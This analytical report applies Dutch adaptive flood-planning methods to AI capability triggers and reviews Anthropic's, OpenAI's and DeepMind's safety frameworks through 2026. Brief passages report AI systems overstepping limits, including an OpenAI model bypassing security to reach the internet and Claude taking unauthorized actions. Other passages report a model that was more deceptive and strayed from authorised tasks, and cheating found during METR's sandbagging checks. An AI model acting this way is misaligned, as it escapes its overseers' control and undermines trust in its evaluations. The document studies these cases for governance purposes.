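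Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's public report that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. By then, the faster progress had lasted about 13 months. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because confirming a change of speed requires observing it for a while.

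A company can decide within a day to respond, but new laws take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. A legislature that enacts both the trigger and the response in advance avoids most of this delay, which is a large part of a trigger's appeal. If measuring and agreeing on the results take two months and building the safeguards takes eight, a well-prepared developer could respond within a year. A government that still had to pass a law would need much longer.

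Flood defences take longer, and construction is often the smaller part of that time. The Dutch proposed the dam that encloses the IJsselmeer in 1913, decided on it in 1918, and built it between 1927 and 1932. Large storm surge barriers have taken 20 to 40 years to plan and build. *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise, Potential Consequences, and Adaptive Strategies in The Netherlands* (van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse, 2022) reports that the Delta Works took about 45 years to complete after the flood of 1953. A later programme to give the rivers more room took 20 years.

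The Dutch have also needed years to agree on what a warning means. In 2017 an expert group that looks for signals for the Delta Programme advised it to pay more attention to a possible acceleration in sea-level rise. The programme commissioned a study of the consequences that year and began listing possible strategies in 2019. The government also started a six-year research programme in 2019, partly to find a way to detect an acceleration with enough confidence.

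### Where the trigger has to be

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every T months, models become dangerous at level D, and the response takes R months. In the R months before models reach D, their capability doubles R/T times. The trigger c therefore has to satisfy:

c ≤ D × 2^(−R/T)

If capability doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months, capability will double three times before the response is ready, so the trigger can be no higher than one eighth of the dangerous level. If the response takes 24 months, the limit falls to one sixty-fourth.

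The best-known doubling times come from METR's work on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR (2026) originally found that this time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. METR has found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though at very different levels. Help with biological weapons may not grow at exactly this rate, but the figure is reasonable for showing how the formula works.

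The table shows the highest safe trigger as a percentage of the dangerous level. The last row assumes that progress becomes twice as fast as the recent trend.

| Doubling time | Response takes 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months | 59% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 3.6 months | 56% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.8 months | 32% | 1% | 0.01% |

At the recent pace, cutting the lead time from 12 months to three lets a developer set its trigger more than five times as high.

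Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, with a 50% success rate. At the recent pace, a government that needs 12 months to respond would need a trigger at 16 hours, and one that needs 24 months would need a trigger at 1.6 hours. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so a government that needed 24 months would have had to start before then. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so evaluators might have struggled to tell whether a model had crossed the 16-hour trigger.

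### False alarms, noisy measurements and jumps

A lower trigger causes more false alarms because it fires while models are still far from dangerous, and progress may stop before they get there. Suppose progress has a 10% chance of stalling before each doubling. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a response that takes 12 months needs a trigger 3.3 doublings below the dangerous level, and about 30% of alarms will be false. A response that takes 24 months needs a trigger 6.7 doublings below, and about half will be false. These false alarms would occur even if the test measured every model perfectly.

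Disagreement about what the measure means can produce equally large errors. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and OpenAI's internal one, which equals 18 months of progress at tenfold growth a year. A government that cared about ordinary research work but set its trigger on the benchmark scale could therefore act 18 months too early.

The measurements are also noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, models take 13 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top. An official who needed 12 months to respond could not have known from this result whether there was a year to spare or the trigger had fired long ago. One reason for the noise is that METR had timed people on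 only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than the time horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about four months of warning. A planner can therefore be fairly confident about T in the formula and still not know whether a model has passed c.

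Sudden jumps are a more serious problem, because the formula assumes smooth growth. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. At tenfold growth a year, the horizon should have risen to about eight hours, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided by March that this was much too conservative.

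If a new model can be up to J times as capable as the one before, a developer may go from a model just below the trigger to one at J times the trigger. To keep the full lead time, planners have to divide c by J. A jump of 2.4 times, like the one between the two Opus models, lowers the trigger for a 12-month response from one tenth of the dangerous level to one twenty-fourth. A jump of more than ten times would take models from just below the original trigger to beyond the dangerous level with no warning. Nobody knows how large the next jump could be, so planners cannot choose a trigger that is safe for every possible jump.

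Some jumps in measured AI ability may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed this range some time ago. A new test of biological skill could also have a range where difficulty barely rises, and testers might discover it only when a model crossed it unexpectedly fast.

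Growth may also speed up after the trigger fires. If progress doubles in speed, T halves and the fraction in the formula is squared, so one tenth becomes one hundredth. Cotra argues that the recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic implies that researchers' own work sped up by much more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their own work, they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

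This speedup may or may not compound. More capable models can speed up research further, but their help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling after the trigger takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A 12-month response then needs a trigger at about 1/14 of the dangerous level, not much lower than before. A 24-month response needs one at about 1/1,400 instead of 1/100. A three-year response would be too late however low the trigger was set.

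### When the sea rises faster

Dutch planners face a similar problem if the Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable. If the sea rises steadily by v per year and the response takes R years, the trigger has to be vR below the level at which the existing defences fail. With a rise of 2 mm a year and 30 years to plan and build, that margin is 6 cm. At 60 mm a year, which might happen late this century with strong warming and rapid ice loss, the margin is 1.8 m.

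Even a smaller rise in sea level could be a problem for the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam. Its designers expected it to close about once a decade, but van Alphen and colleagues report that it might have to close three times a year after a rise of one metre and 30 times a year after 1.5 m. If the Dutch decided to replace it before it had to close more than once a year, they would need the replacement in about 2075 at the earliest in the Delta Programme's usual scenarios, but around 2060 with rapid ice loss and high emissions. With a lead time of 30 years, they would have to decide by 2030 instead of 2045.

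Faster sea-level rise also shortens the life of each new measure. A structure designed for half a metre of rise could last 65 years at first but only 10 by the end of the century. Because a large barrier takes 20 to 40 years to plan and build, engineers would then have to start on the next one before they had finished the last. If the sea rises very fast, new projections change the actions on a pathways map as well as their dates, because some actions last so briefly that it is better to skip them and take a larger step at once.

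The same can happen with AI. Suppose a filter works for models up to four times as capable as those that first made it necessary. If capability grows tenfold a year, the filter lasts about seven months. If its replacement takes 12 months to prepare, the developer has to start preparing it before introducing the filter.

The Dutch have two advantages here. The sea-level scenarios hardly differ before 2050, so the government can keep its present strategy until then and use the time to prepare. Engineers can also do the slow part of a project first. When they expanded the pumping station at IJmuiden, they built foundations large enough for a rise of 85 cm but installed only the pumps needed for 35 cm. They can add more pumps without repeating the slowest and most expensive work. AI planners could also do the slow work first, but they have no comparable period in which all plausible forecasts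 agree.

### Other differences between water and AI

Planners who apply the method to AI have to account for more than speed, because AI developers and models, unlike the sea, can respond to being watched. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which AI tools reviewed the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely but found many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist to help establish that the results were not misleading. Such checks make the results more trustworthy, but they also make evaluations take longer.

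Much of the best evidence about AI is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material, but outsiders could not check the reasoning, and even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. In water planning, by contrast, scientists who disagree about a trend can usually examine the same measurements. If companies and governments reveal evidence of danger only when they have to, a public signpost may give no warning until the response is already due.

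People also disagree more about what an AI plan should achieve. Dutch flood defences have to withstand water levels expected once in 1,000 to 100,000 years, depending on the place. In AI, a developer might want useful products, a security agency might want to prevent attacks, and a civil rights group might care more about discrimination. In the IJsselmeer case, changing one standard moved the date for action by 20 years, so an AI plan that tried to satisfy everyone could have several dates for the same action.

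Finally, the Dutch have often learned from disasters. The flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people and led to the Delta Works, and high water in 1993 and 1995 led to the programme for the rivers. The country survived these events and had time to respond. A government may not have that opportunity after an engineered pandemic, so AI triggers need to rely less on actual damage than Dutch flood policy has.

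### Proposals to use pathways methods for AI

Most proposals to bring these methods to AI have appeared in essays and online posts. One series of posts suggests starting with an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, governments and users each follow their own rules and affect one another. Analysts would then search for policies that are robust across many possible futures, much as researchers did for the Waas. The posts sketch one model for fairness between demographic groups and another for the risk of human extinction, and describe both as very rough.

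A proposal from 2026 recommends open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for AI policy organisations, and perhaps a consultancy to adapt the model to each client. An organisation could use it to prepare for specific events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that left only two days to bring a policy to the right officials. The proposal also identifies a risk that organisations relying on the same model might all miss the same thing. At present, they make different mistakes, so some may be prepared for an event that surprises the others.

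Unlike these projects, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned to combine experts' estimates into probabilities, such as the probability of transformative AI arriving by a given date. An agent-based model can run without these probabilities, but it requires rules for how companies will respond to a law, and people disagree about those too. Running the model with many different rules would show which disagreements matter, but it could not reveal a response that nobody had thought to include.

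The 2026 proposal says its author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. Nobody appears to have published a full pathways plan for AI either, with sell-by dates, transfers between actions and trigger values. The closest existing policies contain individual triggers and responses, but few specify what should happen when the first response stops working.

### An illustrative map for one objective

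The map below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Its single objective is to keep the risk that a novice builds a biological weapon with a model's help below an agreed level. The capability measure doubles every 3.6 months, and today's best model scores 10.

| Action | Sufficient up to a score of | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 100 | Already in place |
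| Filter dangerous answers | 400 | 8 months |
| Restrict advanced biology to verified users | 1,600 | 12 months |
| Require DNA suppliers to screen every order | No limit | 24 months |

```
Months from now           0           12     19     26        36
Tests only                ============X
Filters                               o======X
Verified users                        o======o======X
DNA screening                         o======o======o=========>
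```

A double line shows when an action is sufficient, X marks its tipping point, and o marks a point where the government can transfer to it from another action. The government can add filters after 12 months, restrict access after 19 and introduce screening after 26, or it can skip the filters, the access restrictions or both. All four routes meet the objective if each new action is ready in time.

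The latest starting date for each action is the tipping point of the action it replaces minus the new action's lead time. The next table shows these dates for the route that uses every action, at three rates of progress.

| Start work on | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | In 15 months | In 4 months | 2 months ago |
| Verified users | In 25 months | In 7 months | 2 months ago |
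| DNA screening | In 27 months | In 2 months | 11 months ago |

In the middle scenario, the government needs DNA screening last but has to start work on it first. The trigger for screening is a score of about 16, compared with 22 for filters and 40 for verified access. A single 2.4-fold jump in the score would take more than four months off the schedule, and the government would already be late with screening. Planners who assigned the lowest trigger to the first action on the map would put the triggers in the wrong order.

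The map also assumes that developers keep their models on their own servers. If someone releases a model with a score of 100 for download, filters and user checks no longer help, because people can remove or avoid them. The government would then have to switch directly from tests to screening in month 12, and because screening has a lead time of 24 months, work on it should have started a year ago.

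An adaptive plan for screening differs little from a fixed robust action unless progress is slow and developers keep dangerous models on their servers. Starting now may burden DNA suppliers two years earlier than necessary, but waiting could leave the public unprotected for a year. There is still a good case for waiting on filters, at least in the two slower scenarios.

In the fastest scenario, none of the later actions can be ready in time, so the remaining option is to hold back the models until the safeguards are ready. The lead time then delays the product instead of leaving people exposed, and the trigger can be set much closer to the dangerous level. But the public is safe only if every developer with a comparable model does the same.

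## If-then commitments at AI companies

In 2023 AI companies began promising to hold back dangerous models until the right safeguards were ready. Each of these if-then commitments is a small adaptive plan in which a capability threshold triggers a set of safeguards. Anthropic, whose commitment has the longest history, treated one threshold as crossed in May 2025, rewrote the policy in February 2026 and declared another threshold met in November 2026.

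### The original design

METR developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky in 2023, a year before his work on tripwires. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

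In the general form Karnofsky described in 2024, safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. In Anthropic's policy, one such capability was helping people make biological weapons. The safeguards were filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require. This is comparable to a pathways map that shows only the first transfer.

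The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for some warning time. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase, and to set the test threshold a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just under the threshold could therefore increase fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

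Anthropic had trouble carrying out its testing commitments. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. In one subject it had not designed the tests around the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because rushing had made the tests worse.

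METR's 2023 proposal also included an escape clause that let a developer keep going if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. But the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how the company broadened it in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If a company has four close rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of lacking equivalent safeguards, there is a 59% chance that at least one rival lacks them and the company can use the clause.

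### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025).

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that could undermine human control |
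| Response | Keep specific safeguards against weapons; for the other dangers, pursue published goals and report on the risk | Adequate safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level | A documented case that the risk is acceptable, with a recommended level of security for each threshold |
| Delay | Promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors | No deployment at High without adequate safeguards; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has set standards for it | No general release until internal reviewers accept the case |
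| If rivals lack safeguards | The strongest measures are recommendations to the industry | OpenAI may relax its requirements after acknowledging this publicly | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies allow themselves to depart from their commitments if competitors are less careful, and all three judge their own models. They differ most on automated research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and its main response is to work towards a list of safety goals. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, and OpenAI would halt development if it were reached. Anthropic's threshold should therefore be reached much earlier, but OpenAI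 promises a much stronger response.

### Activating the ASL-3 safeguards

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. The company would vet users who needed exemptions, filter questions and answers in real time, review conversations afterwards with slower and more capable tools, and quickly patch any new method of getting round the filters. It activated the safeguards seven months later, in May 2025. That is close to the eight months assumed in the biological-weapons example, though some of the work had started before the outline was published.

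Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, not because it had shown that its models were dangerous. The models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. This choice about the burden of proof matters as much as the choice of test. In the invented trial with 20 novices in each group, the estimated effect of the model ranged from −4 to 44 percentage points. A policy that requires proof of danger would not trigger safeguards after that result, but one that requires proof that the effect is below 10 points would. Anthropic's approach makes missed alarms less likely and false alarms more likely.

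The company then looked for evidence that the risk was high. It supported a large randomised trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous in February 2026, nine months after activation. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore does not know whether its first alarm was false.

The uncertainty also undermined another aim of the policy, which was for the crossing of a threshold to give Anthropic evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. A developer can install its own filters because it cannot rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for imposing burdens on everyone else.

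On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement, which took effect later that month, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people the security had to stop. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. That may well be right, but when a company makes a change this late, it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether it is a sensible correction or a convenient one.

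The safeguards are the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. Anthropic found them feasible at a reasonable cost, and other companies introduced similar filters. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without a public commitment. Many busy teams had to build the filters into products, deal with blocked customers and decide on exemptions, and the commitment gave them a common goal.

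Companies also have to keep a response in force. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An adaptive plan needs signposts for the condition of its safeguards as well as for the danger, much as the Environment Agency monitors both the sea and the flood walls.

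Anthropic has since made the response more selective. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and vetted organisations can apply to use it. False alarms therefore do less harm, because biologists with a good reason can still get answers.

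The policy's next biological threshold concerns help with novel weapons, and the evidence is again hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Without a rule for combining the time estimate with the feasibility score, the decision rests on judgement.

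### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic also now specifies safeguards only for the next level, instead of two levels ahead.

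The company argued that risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore listed what it would do regardless of others separately from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises both lists as of version 3.4.

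| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts that novel weapons require | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more subjects, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against theft by states |
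| Misaligned AI with extensive access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and improve tests of models and filters | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

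The second column lists specific tasks and the third describes how safe the world should be, so a developer could complete every task in its own plan and still fall well short of the recommendation. Anthropic acknowledges this and promises to report on the gap.

Anthropic introduced two documents for this purpose. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company publicly grades its progress toward them. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to continue. It can also cover models used only internally. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report if the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but continues partly because its own contribution is small.

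The Roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined success of all outside participants in its reward programme at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings between April and September. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been visible.

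An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases involving "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A company two months ahead would therefore have to wait about two months at most. Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match competitors, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. Neither promise applies in a close race where some rivals are careless.

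Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. In April it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances. It later allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. The rest of those staff still get a lightly redacted version.

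### Arguments about dropping the pause

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since early 2025. In his account, the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He does not regard a large voluntary pause as one of the original aims. He thinks the policies succeeded in making companies work urgently on safeguards where the target was difficult but achievable, as with the filters.

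The higher levels set targets that no company could meet alone. People understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within about two years. RAND had judged the strongest form of such security impossible at the time without help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have met the requirement in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect was similar.

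This created pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds. Declaring that one had could have severely damaged the company, with little benefit to the public if its rivals carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but says he felt it. A trigger whose response would badly hurt the company can therefore make the signpost less reliable, because the people who assess it would also be harmed by the response.

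Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm the world in a useful way. There may be a long period when a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then might look deluded, while its competitors gained staff and investors. He thinks some competitors would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He would still consider pausing in some circumstances, but does not trust himself to define them in advance.

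Critics on LessWrong, an online forum with frequent discussion of AI safety, were less forgiving. One had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was saddened that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for securing regulation, as the critic thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation. They say its efforts up to March 2026 fell short of what its own reasoning implied.

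Their overall verdict was mixed. They first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A broken promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits high risk but defends deployment will draw much less. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

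They became more positive on closer reading, because Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, since the escape clause allowed it to continue. They concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

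In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz takes a stricter view of commitments in general. He thinks a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event, but he wants companies to honour the threshold anyway. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky without technically crossing it.

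Karnofsky has the stronger argument about the highest levels, because a response gives no protection if nobody can carry it out. His argument is weaker as a defence of removing the pause from every level. Anthropic could have kept a short mandatory delay, say 30 days with a public explanation, for any threshold it crossed without adequate safeguards. This would have harmed its business far less than an indefinite pause, and so created less pressure to misread the tests. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that the company could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

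### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a trigger can change as models approach it.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Turned its threshold for models that can copy and adapt themselves into a checkpoint for more tests, and added one for speeding up AI development |
| March 2025 | Split the new threshold in two: automating an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically accelerating progress |
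| 10 February 2026 | Decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the entry-level job, but said this was becoming hard to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level threshold and defined the other as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | Clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where help from AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |
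| 10 November 2026 | Declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future progress |

Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. The company removed the threshold two weeks after deciding that its latest model had not crossed it, which fits Mowshowitz's prediction that companies will move inconvenient thresholds. However, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 fits the more favourable half of the prediction, because the company had published it despite deciding that the policy did not require one.

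An example in the policy matches Cotra's upper estimate that algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. In the example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so two years' progress increases effective compute 81-fold. To make that progress in one year while compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

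Outside reviewers doubted some of Anthropic's assessments. In its February Risk Report, the company concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR found the argument inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In August, the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

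*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet reached two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates.

Zinner traces how Anthropic's statements changed as it prepared to go public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

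One day earlier, the company had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Both statements can be true, since the first concerned a single model and the other the company's expected progress. But anyone who read only the model's safety document would have missed the warning.

Acting on a forecast avoids waiting a long time to confirm a change of speed, but it makes the trigger harder to check. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models, and did not say which models it meant or when it expected them.

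The prepared response consists mainly of tasks in Anthropic's own plan, including security research and logging critical development work so that AI can search the logs for signs of sabotage. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic has activated part of its policy. In its filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a delay. The promise to delay when in the lead would apply only if no competitor were close behind.

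### Delays and withheld releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless slowed down several times that autumn. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous job.

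According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

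On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not to respond to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

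Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Finally, the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

These measures differ in how far the companies had bound themselves beforehand.

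| Measure | What set it off | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could no longer show that the risk was low | Triggered response |
| Anthropic's pause in some training, reported in September 2026 | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Discretion after an incident, with criteria for ending it |
| OpenAI's training delay, September 2026 | A model's unauthorised internet access | Discretion after an incident |
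| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment test results | Closest to a triggered response |
| Anthropic's automated-research safeguards, November 2026 | Expected doubling of the pace of progress | Triggered response, without a required delay |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Management's judgement | Discretion |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Management's judgement | Discretion |
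| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Completion of any model that advances the frontier | Fixed rule |

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed a test had the if-then structure. But the test concerned the model's behavior, while the original if-then commitments focused mainly on capability, and a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable.

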